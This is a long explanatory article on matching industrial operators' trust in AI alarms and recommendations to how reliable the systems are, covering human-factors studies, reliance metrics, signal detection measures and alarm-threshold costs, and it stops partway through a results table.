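# Calibrating operators' trust in industrial AI: alarms, recommendations and operating limits

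## What calibrated trust means in a plant

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in an automated system to how well the system performs. In industry, those people are operators, meaning anyone who runs, inspects or maintains equipment and decides what to do with the system's output. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying trust calibration in the 1980s. The subject has come up again now that AI systems raise alarms and recommend actions in factories, process plants, warehouses and control rooms.

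These systems differ in what they give the operator. A fault detector monitors vibration, temperature or motor current and raises an alarm when the readings are abnormal. A visual inspection system photographs parts and sorts good ones from defective ones. A recommender proposes settings, such as a furnace temperature or a feed rate, for the operator to accept or change. An assistant built on a language model answers questions in ordinary sentences, often with access to manuals and maintenance records, and can suggest what to check next.

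Suppose a fault detector on a cooling-water pump uses a model to read vibration from sensors on the housing, and in the middle of a night shift it flags a bearing. The operator can send a fitter to inspect it, which takes an hour and may mean stopping the line, or can log the alarm and leave the pump running. If the detector has been right all year, the operator may have stopped doing the weekly round with a handheld meter, so a bearing that wears in a way the model does not detect will run until it seizes. After two false alarms last month, on the other hand, the operator may clear tonight's alarm without looking and miss a bearing that is failing.

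### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Nearly every later study has adopted this definition. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether someone follows, checks, overrules or ignores the system. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

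Circumstances often keep operators from acting on their trust or distrust of automation. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. In the pump case, an operator who leaves an alarm unanswered may trust the detector completely but have no fitter to send. Another may distrust the detector completely but inspect every flagged bearing because site rules require it. A manager who infers trust from the alarm log will misjudge both operators, as will one who infers reliance from a questionnaire about trust.

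Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs in the current conditions. Over-trust is trust above what that performance warrants, and under-trust (Lee and See write "distrust") is trust below it. More trust is therefore not always better, as Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Trust is Enough?* against decades of effort to raise users' trust. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment. They propose that a healthy tendency to trust lies in a moderate-to-high range, and they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust. A plant can't simply adopt this range, because the respondents had watched a short video, and because "I mostly trust it" is over-trust if the detector misses half of all failing gearboxes. The plant has to compare questionnaire answers with the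 detector's own record.

### Acting on alarms and acting on silence

An operator commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, for instance by stripping down a sound bearing because the detector flagged it. An error of omission is a failure to act on something the system did not flag. The two errors correspond to two habits. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm; reliance on silence is taking no action because it has raised none. (Many papers call the latter simply "reliance".) For an operator who goes along with the detector every time, the outcomes are these:

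| | Bearing is sound | Bearing is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and the operator complies | Needless strip-down: error of commission | Repair in time |
| Silence, and the operator does nothing | Pump runs on, rightly | Pump seizes: error of omission |

An operator may have good reason to comply with a detector's alarms but not to rely on its silence, or the reverse. If engineers set the detector to alarm at the slightest sign of wear, it will flag many sound bearings but miss few failing ones. Its silence is then more reliable than its alarms, and an operator who trusts both equally will trust the alarms too much or the silence too little.

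Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to adopt automated advice, or to miss what the system fails to flag, without independent checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it more narrowly, as users deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. That description fits commission well but omission less well, because an operator who relies on the system to flag problems has often not looked for evidence at all. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

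### The simulated milk plant

The experiments behind much of this used a simulated dairy. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk leaving the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can either type in the pump rate or hand the pump to an automatic controller. The experimenters made the pump deliver a different rate from the one requested, or made its display misreport the rate. After each run, participants marked how far they trusted the pump on a line from "not at all" to "extremely high".

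Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, reported two experiments in this kind of simulated process control. Participants' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Trust and use had a high positive correlation, as participants used the automation they trusted and switched to manual control where they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less, much as the pump operator let the weekly round lapse.

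In one study, participants who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of that component less, but their trust in an independent component of the same system held. If this carries over to a plant, false alarms about bearing wear could make operators trust the same detector less on seal leaks, without affecting their trust in the site's inspection cameras. It is unclear whether operators would treat two modules with the same vendor's logo as one component.

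Trust only partly explained how much people used automation. John Lee, later co-author of Lee and See, ran four experiments on a simulated semi-automatic pasteurisation plant for his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee fitted a time-series model to the ratings. Trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used the automatic controllers. The third experiment found the same pattern with different faults, and the fourth confirmed that people watched automation more often when they didn't trust it. Some of the model's fit came from the individual biases,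 which corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation and had little to do with how the pump was behaving.

In the same simulated process, participants switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But very few switched to automatic when a disturbance disrupted their manual control, Lee and Moray (1992) reported in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*. They stayed in manual even when that led to a catastrophic failure. Low trust in the automatic controller can't easily explain this, since the disturbance affected manual control.

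Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later turned the balance of trust and self-confidence into a computational model. Trust at step n is

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

where B is the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, ε is random fluctuation, and s, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast trust follows belief. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill in the same way. When self-confidence exceeds trust by more than a threshold, the operator takes manual control; when trust exceeds self-confidence by as much, the operator hands over to the automation. In between, the current mode persists.

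In this equation, trust changes more slowly than belief. Suppose s is 0.1, trust and belief are both 0.9, and a fault suddenly lowers belief to 0.5. Trust is still 0.86 after one step and about 0.64 after ten. An operator can therefore keep using a detector for some time after their opinion of it has fallen, and keep avoiding one that has been repaired.

Gao and Lee also separate automation that people can judge at any time from automation that they can judge only while using it. An air traffic controller can watch how the radar performs without acting on it, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only when they sort with it. In their model, an operator who has switched off this second kind of automation gets no new evidence, and belief drifts back towards its initial level. A recommender of furnace settings is closer to the sorter, because an operator who always sets the furnace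 by hand never sees what the recommended setting would have done. The operator's initial doubt can then last indefinitely, however much the recommender improves.

Jieun Lee's replication gives some reason for caution about the milk-plant results. She recruited 12 male students, trained each for at least eight sessions, and tested them all on nine combinations of pump and display faults. She dropped the data from three who let the vat run out of bounds and crashed the plant. Among the remaining nine, trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. Faults in the pump's actual delivery had no overall effect on trust that she could distinguish from chance, although participants scored lower with a pump that ran a constant 10% too fast (91) than with one that erred at random (95). Three of the nine ran the pump by hand throughout and three left it on automatic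 throughout, so the faults did not affect the choice of mode for two-thirds of them. As a group, they used automatic control far more than the original participants had.

Jieun Lee plausibly attributes the heavier use of automation to people having grown used to automatic machines in the decades between the studies. Nine people are also too few to show that an effect is absent, and the data from the three who crashed might have looked different. The replication does not undermine the idea that people respond to a machine's visible errors, but it weakens the stronger claim that trust drops at any sign of incompetence. A plant should not count on operators noticing a steady drift in a recommender from slightly worse results alone.

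### Misuse, disuse and the fit of trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people fail in using automation, which they called misuse and disuse. According to Lee and See, misuse covers failures that occur when people unknowingly violate an assumption the automation depends on and rely on it inappropriately, while disuse covers failures that occur when people reject what the automation can do. Their industrial example of disuse comes from Zuboff's 1988 field studies, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and the mills lost part of the benefit. Misuse and disuse are behaviours that may stem from the attitudes of over-trust and under-trust, respectively.

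Lee and See judge whether trust fits a system's capability by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. On a graph of one against the other, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a change of sensor cuts the share of failing bearings that a detector catches from 95% to 60%, and the operator's trust falls only slightly, resolution is poor. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and modes, so that an operator trusts the detector on bearings but doubts it on gearboxes. Temporal specificity means that trust also changes as capability varies over time, for example by dropping during start-up, when vibration is erratic, and returning once the pump runs steadily.

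These distinctions matter because an operator's trust can match a system's average performance and still be wrong for individual machines. If a detector is excellent on pumps and poor on gearboxes, an operator who trusts it moderately on both trusts it too little on pumps and too much on gearboxes. Muir and Moray's evidence suggests that operators do not automatically adjust their trust to each case, since participants in their research let distrust spread across the functions of a component.

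Operators can base their trust on what Lee and See call performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A new detector has no record in the plant, so early trust has to rest on something other than its past performance there. Muir expected trust to begin with the machine's predictability and end in faith, but in the 1996 experiments she and Moray found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. Jieun Lee found that dependability, the sense that one can count on the machine as a whole, predicted trust best at every stage.

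An operator who is inclined to trust automation does not necessarily over-trust it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Based on that result, screening out trusting applicants would remove some of the better monitors.

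Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, credit Muir's 1987 work with the idea of calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches what a system can do. They expect people with calibrated trust to neither misuse nor disuse the system, but calibrated trust alone does not ensure this. The participants who drove the milk plant to failure by hand could have judged the automatic controller accurately and still not used it, because they overestimated their own control. For the pump operator, skill at judging a bearing by ear therefore matters as much as the detector's record.

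Most of this evidence comes from people trained on a simulation for the experiment. Jieun Lee paid her participants 2,460 yen a session, and they lost little if the milk burnt, so her study only weakly meets the "stand to lose by it" part of the definition. Experience also affects initial trust. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Evidence from real production lines is harder to find. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of worker-centred manufacturing, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) note that a European Commission roadmap already includes adaptive automation with trust calibration among its target technologies. The reviews they draw on find that manufacturing research has focused much less on worker autonomy, trust and stress than on the technology.

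## Testing whether operators rely too much or too little

A plant cannot tell from results with students in a simulated dairy whether its own night shift would catch a detector's mistakes. Newer experiments have much the same weakness. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them tested lay people or online crowd workers. The experiments' methods are still useful because a plant can apply them to its own operators and equipment before the system goes live.

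### Running the test

Nearly all of these experiments use a procedure from research on how people take advice, known as the judge-advisor system. A person judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. For the bearing detector, the test could run like this:

1. Engineers collect vibration records from bearings that fitters later opened, so the true condition of each bearing is on file.
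2. They run the detector on the records and select cases, including a set in which its output was wrong.
3. An operator studies each record without the detector's output, decides whether the bearing is sound or failing, and rates their confidence.
4. The operator sees the output as it will appear in the control room, makes a final decision and rates their confidence again.
5. At the end, the operator rates their trust in the detector and estimates how many cases they got right.

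It takes a minute to ask people how many of their answers they think were correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) subtracts the actual number from this estimate to show whether people overrate their own judgement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) adds an attention check, in which participants pick out the features that the AI highlighted before they decide again. A plant could ask operators which bearing the alarm concerned.

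The wrong outputs used in the test should come from the detector's own record if possible. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn to recognise, from random errors. If all errors were random, operators could do no better than always follow the detector or always follow their own judgement, whichever is more accurate on average. If engineers invent the errors, they may leave out real patterns, such as false alarms whenever the neighbouring compressor starts, and so give operators no fair chance to spot the errors.

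In this test, operators commit to an answer before they see the system's output, whereas in the control room the alarm usually comes first. Answering first may make them think harder than they would on shift, in which case the test will understate over-reliance. A plant can check this by showing some operators the output from the start on a matched set of cases and comparing their final decisions with those of the others.

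The stakes of a real decision are harder to reproduce in a test. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies with crowd workers and finds that researchers mostly set pay by rule of thumb, without explaining the amount. It warns that money can replace the stakes of the decision as the participant's main motive. Working operators understand how serious a seized pump is, but they know that no pump will seize during the test. If they suspect that managers will use the scores to judge them, they may override the detector more often to look vigilant.

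### Two shares instead of one agreement rate

For a yes-or-no judgement, the operator's first answer, the detector's output and the final answer can combine in eight ways. In four of them the detector only confirms what the operator already thought. If the operator then sticks to that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the detector or on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the cases of initial agreement and calculate two shares from the rest:

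Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew when to follow the system would score 1 on each. Suppose operators A and B each judge 200 records. Alone, each operator is right on 152 of them, and the detector is right on 180. For each operator, there are 40 records where the detector is right and the operator is wrong, and 12 where the operator is right and the detector is wrong. Neither operator changes an answer that matches the detector's.

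| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements corrected (relative AI reliance) | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 34 of 40 (0.85) |
| Right judgements kept (relative self-reliance) | 5 of 12 (0.42) | 11 of 12 (0.92) |
| Final decisions that agree with the detector | 183 of 200 (91.5%) | 183 of 200 (91.5%) |
| Final decisions that are right | 173 of 200 (86.5%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |

A manager could not tell the operators apart by agreement alone. Their switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person went over to the system, is also the same, at 35 of 52. But A gave up 7 of 12 right judgements, while B gave up one. A also kept 12 wrong judgements that the detector could have corrected, so A relies on it too much in some cases and too little in others. Telling A to trust the detector less would probably reduce the first error but increase the second, so A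 needs help telling good advice from bad.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) turns this into a single number by dividing the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often. Operator A's ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.2, and operator B's is about 10.

The same calculation casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' conclusions. They asked 200 crowd workers to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice that was wrong half the time. In the group that got the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Yet these participants changed their first answer about 30% of the time when it was wrong and 28% of the time when it was right,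 a ratio of about 1.05, so it seems more likely that they mostly stuck with their first answers.

Reporting only one of the shares can make a design change look successful when it has only led people to follow the system more often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but participants who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation.

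The scoring needs a small change for recommended settings, because a recommendation can be wrong and still be better than the operator's own estimate. If the right furnace temperature is 880 degrees, an operator who first says 840 and then accepts a recommendation of 870 has relied on the system correctly. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* scores numerical estimates by whether following the advice would have brought the person closer to the answer. Engineers would still have to agree on the right temperature for each past case, but they may know only that certain settings gave good product.

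### Measuring responses to alarms and to silence

Compliance and reliance on silence need separate measures. The share of alarms that operators act on is a poor measure of compliance, because a cautious operator would have inspected many of the flagged bearings anyway. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) instead measure how much the alarm changes what operators do compared with when they work unaided. In their experiment, 80 students sorted faulty from intact products on a screen, first alone for 60 trials and later with an alarm system for 200.

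The measure comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. It separates how well someone can tell faulty from sound (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before they call something faulty (the criterion, c). Both come from the hit rate H, the share of faulty items that the person calls faulty, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound items that the person calls faulty:

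d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A low or negative c means that the person calls items faulty readily. The experimenters calculate c three times: for the unaided block, for items with an alarm and for items without one. Then

compliance = c(unaided) − c(alarm)

reliance on silence = c(silence) − c(unaided)

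Suppose an operator working alone calls 80% of failing bearings and 20% of healthy ones faulty, which gives d′ = 1.68 and c = 0. When the detector raises an alarm, the operator calls 95% of failing bearings and 60% of healthy ones faulty, so c falls to −0.95 and compliance is 0.95. When the detector is silent, the operator calls 50% of failing bearings and 5% of healthy ones faulty, so c rises to 0.82 and reliance on silence is 0.82. The operator responds to both alarms and silence, but slightly more strongly to alarms.

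Whether 0.95 is too much depends on how often the alarms are right. In signal detection theory, the ideal criterion after an alarm is ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′, where p is the share of alarms that are real faults. This assumes that half the test bearings are failing, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and the operator's reading is independent of the detector's. The ideal is −1.31 for p = 0.9, so this operator complies too little, but it is −0.50 for p = 0.7, in which case the same operator complies too much. In practice this is only a rough guide, since an operator who reads the same vibration trace as the detector is hardly independent of it.

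The unaided and aided blocks must contain the same share of failing bearings, or the criterion will shift for reasons unrelated to the detector. A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

### How many wrong outputs to plant

Operator A's relative self-reliance of 0.42 is based on 5 of 12 cases, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.72. This may indicate a problem, but 12 cases are too few to estimate its size with any precision.

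Perfect scores can also mislead when the test is short. If an operator misses each planted error with probability p, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 60, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.049, so an operator with no misses in 60 trials has a miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. After 12 trials without a miss, the upper bound is 22%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials. If twelve operators each catch five out of five planted errors, their 60 catches support the 5% bound only for the crew's average miss rate. Each operator's own miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

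Measuring relative self-reliance takes more planted errors than this, because it counts only the cases in which the operator was right at first. If operators alone judge 80% of these cases correctly, 75 planted errors yield about 60 usable ones. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, it would take a natural mix of 750 records to get 75 errors, and each operator would need 25 hours to judge them at two minutes a case.

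Engineers therefore have to include more errors in the test than the detector makes in service. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate but chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Participants got no feedback during the scored cases; with it, they could have worked out that the advice was poor and changed how they used it. A plant could let operators practise with feedback on a natural mix of cases, so that they learn the detector's real accuracy, and then score them without feedback on a set with extra errors. Operators who notice the extra errors may still become warier than they would be on shift. Engineers should also recalculate overall accuracy using the detector's normal error rate, because the raw test score would make the detector look worse than it is.

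### Comparing person, system and both together

The test measures the accuracy of the operator's first judgements, the detector's outputs and the final decisions. A plant needs all three figures. Operator A's accuracy rose from 76% alone to 86.5% with the detector, which would look like a success if a report left out that the detector alone was 90% accurate.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better alone, the combination did better than the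 person by 0.46. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to follow the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. By this reasoning, a plant should expect better results from pairing a detector with a skilled vibration analyst than with a new hire, even though the new hire has more to gain from the advice.

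These averages describe older systems that people used only briefly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, a median of 30 task trials and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations, whereas without it they fell short by 0.17. The evidence for a difference is weak because its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69 and no study set out to compare participants who got feedback with participants who didn't. Still, operators work with a detector for months and often learn what the fitter found, so the older average is probably too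 pessimistic for a plant that passes those findings on. A plant that tests only on launch day may also judge its operators too harshly, and should repeat the test after some weeks of practice.

When the final decisions are less accurate than the detector alone, the operator's review, as the plant has set it up, is making decisions worse on the cases tested. This result alone doesn't justify removing the operator, because the test contains only faults that somebody later identified, and operators also deal with situations that the detector has no data on.

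Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) scores decisions by their payoffs, and distinguishes losses caused by relying too much or too little from losses that arise because people can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose missing a failing bearing costs 20 times as much as a needless inspection. If A's 27 wrong decisions were all needless inspections and B's 15 were all missed bearings, B would be more accurate but would cost the plant about 11 times as much as A.

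### Why a questionnaire cannot replace the test

Operators' trust ratings may not show how much they rely on the detector, though asking for ratings takes far less work than collecting records and planting errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* found that when people reported less trust, their reliance did not consistently change to match. The paper reviewed only six studies, and this finding depends heavily on one of them, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people saw the AI make errors, lowered their trust ratings and continued to over-rely on it.

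*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports larger gaps between how people rate AI assistants and how much they rely on them. Ratings and reliance mostly matched, but among participants who got no feedback, reliance was unrelated to the assistants' quality. Their ratings still partly reflected quality, as they rated the unhelpful assistants less persuasive and more deceptive. If operators behave like this, a survey could show that a crew is suitably sceptical even though it still follows bad recommendations.

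Two other results suggest that questionnaires predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, trust ratings correlated at 0.31 with reliance on silence and had no significant correlation with compliance with alarms. A plant would learn little from such ratings about how its operators respond to alarms.

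Circumstances explain part of the gap between how much people say they trust a system and how much they rely on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students called AI poor at mathematics but used it heavily anyway, in one case because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Trust ratings are therefore useful alongside the test. If an operator follows wrong alarms while reporting low trust, a manager should look at staffing and site rules before training anyone on the detector's limits.

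### What agreement can and cannot measure

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to much of this approach. They point out that researchers use how often people agree with an AI system to measure both trust and reliance, which are different things. They also argue that trust calibration assumes a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed choice between known options. In their example, a hiker in fog follows correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter on it from a storm, slips and is injured. Knowing that the advice deserved trust does little to show whether taking the path was a good decision, since the hiker could also have waited or turned back.

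The complaint about agreement is right, and a plant can address it by reporting the test results as reliance and asking operators about trust separately. Leaving out cases where the operator and detector agreed at first, and scoring the rest against the true condition, also removes much of the ambiguity in a raw count. But the test can't distinguish between reasons for switching to the detector's answer. An operator may switch out of trust, fatigue or fear of blame, and the two shares would be the same.

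Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Whether a bearing is worn is such a problem, because a fitter can open the housing and look. The decision to stop the line tonight is less clear-cut, because it depends on a delivery due in the morning, whether there is a spare in the store and how much risk the site will accept. Experienced managers may disagree about it even after a fitter has inspected the bearing. Scoring that decision as right or wrong would mean inventing an answer, so the test should score the diagnosis and leave the shutdown decision to discussion.

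The test should also let operators ask for another reading or a colleague's opinion instead of answering "sound" or "failing", as they can on shift. Engineers should count these requests separately. An operator who asks for a second reading on most of the planted errors has noticed something wrong with them, and forcing a choice between the two answers would have recorded some of those cases as over-reliance.

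## Setting the alarm threshold

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, half of the products were faulty. Bearings fail far less often, and when faults are rare, even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. How many are false depends heavily on the threshold, which is how abnormal a reading must be before the detector raises an alarm.

### Why rare faults make most alarms false

Suppose the bearing detector covers 1,000 machine-days, where a machine-day is one machine running for one day, and a fault is present on 10 of them. The base rate is then 1%. The engineers are choosing between two settings:

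| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults detected | 90% | 70% |
| Share of sound machine-days flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| Real alarms | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | about 5 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 3 |
| Predictive value of an alarm | 15% | 59% |

The false alarms come from the 990 sound machine-days. Five per cent of 990 is 49.5, which swamps the 9 real alarms. With base rate b, detection rate H and false-alarm rate F, the predictive value is

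predictive value = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Working in odds is often easier. The odds that an alarm is real are the odds of a fault before the alarm, b ÷ (1 − b), multiplied by H ÷ F. Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99. The sensitive setting multiplies them by 18 and the strict setting by 140. An alarm is more likely real than false only if H ÷ F is above 99, so even a detector that catches every fault has to flag fewer than about 1% of sound machine-days.

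Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value. Many plants reduce that value further by setting low thresholds. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a fail-safe approach in safety-related industries, where designers set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm, in order to miss as few critical events as possible.

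Engineers can't calculate the predictive value from a supplier's detection and false-alarm rates alone, because it also depends on how often faults occur at the plant. On a test set in which half the bearings are failing, 95% of the sensitive setting's alarms would be real. If better maintenance halves the plant's faults to 5 in 1,000 machine-days, the predictive value at that setting drops from 15% to about 8%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Engineers therefore need the plant's own fault records, preferably split by machine type and operating mode, since start-ups and steady running may have quite different base rates.

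At both settings, a machine is almost always free of faults when the alarm is silent. A fault is present on about 0.1% of silent machine-days at the sensitive setting and 0.3% at the strict one. Operators would struggle to notice that difference from experience, although the strict setting misses three faults and the sensitive setting only one.

### The cost rule

The usual way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let C(false) be the cost of a needless check and C(miss) the extra loss when a fault goes unnoticed instead of being caught. If operators check every alarm, the detector should raise one whenever

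p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false)

where p is the probability of a fault given the reading. This is the same as requiring p to exceed C(false) ÷ [C(false) + C(miss)]. If a seized pump costs 50 times as much as a needless inspection, an alarm is worth raising at any probability above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

This p applies to the least convincing reading that still triggers an alarm, so engineers shouldn't compare the 2% with the average predictive value of 15%. Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one adds 2 real alarms and about 45 false ones, so only 4.3% of the added alarms are real. The move is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than about 22 times as bad as a needless check, so it is worthwhile at a ratio of 50. At that ratio, the errors at the sensitive setting (one miss and 49.5 false alarms) are as bad as 99.5 needless checks, compared with about 155 at the strict setting.

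All of this assumes that operators check every alarm. If they check only a share r of them, chosen without regard to which are real, the costs become

sensitive setting: 500 − 400.5 × r

strict setting: 500 − 345 × r

The 500 is the cost of missing all ten faults. The sensitive setting stays cheaper only if operators check its alarms at least 86% as often as they would check the strict setting's. The threshold therefore depends on how much operators' response declines as false alarms increase, which the standard rule does not include.

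### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

After repeated false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding. Breznitz described this effect in 1984 and called it "cry wolf". Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). In their study, 138 students worked on a demanding hand-eye task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

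Psychologists call this probability matching, and as a way of guessing it is inefficient. Someone who treats every alarm as real when 75% are real is right 75% of the time. Someone who treats a random 75% of them as real is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). For the bearing detector, the response pattern decides which setting catches more faults:

| How operators respond to alarms | Faults caught, sensitive setting | Faults caught, strict setting |
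|---|---|---|
| Check every alarm | 9 | 7 |
| Check in proportion to predictive value | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Check only if most alarms are real | 0 | 7 |

In the middle row, operators check 15% of the alarms at the sensitive setting and so find 15% of the 9 real ones. At the strict setting they check 59% and find 4.1 of 7. If each miss counts as 50 needless checks, the totals also reverse, to the equivalent of about 438 needless checks for the sensitive setting and 298 for the strict one. In the bottom row, operators want each decision to be right more often than not, so they ignore every alarm at the sensitive setting. With misses weighted this heavily, they should check every alarm at either setting.

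A plant may be able to talk operators out of matching. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people match even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to exploit, but that many rate the better strategy as superior once someone describes it. The paper treats matching as an intuitive response that deliberation can override but often doesn't. A plant could therefore explain the costs and make checking every alarm a site rule, instead of leaving each operator to settle on how often to check. However, the paper did not study alarms on a night shift, and the plant would need enough staff to follow a rule that sends a fitter out to 50 false alarms.

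Answering an alarm also took Bliss and colleagues' students away from their main task, so matching may partly have been a way to limit effort. An operator with nothing else to do might check more than 15% of the alarms, and one dealing with three other problems might check fewer. The 1.4 and 4.1 are best taken as showing only the direction of the effect, and a plant should use its own measured response rates in the calculation.

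### False alarms against misses

In principle, false alarms should affect only compliance with alarms, because they show nothing about whether silence is safe, and misses should affect only reliance on silence. Earlier work by Meyer implied this independence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested it with 32 students who used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and one had an aid that missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

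| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to report a failure that the aid flagged | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity (d′) of the final decisions | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

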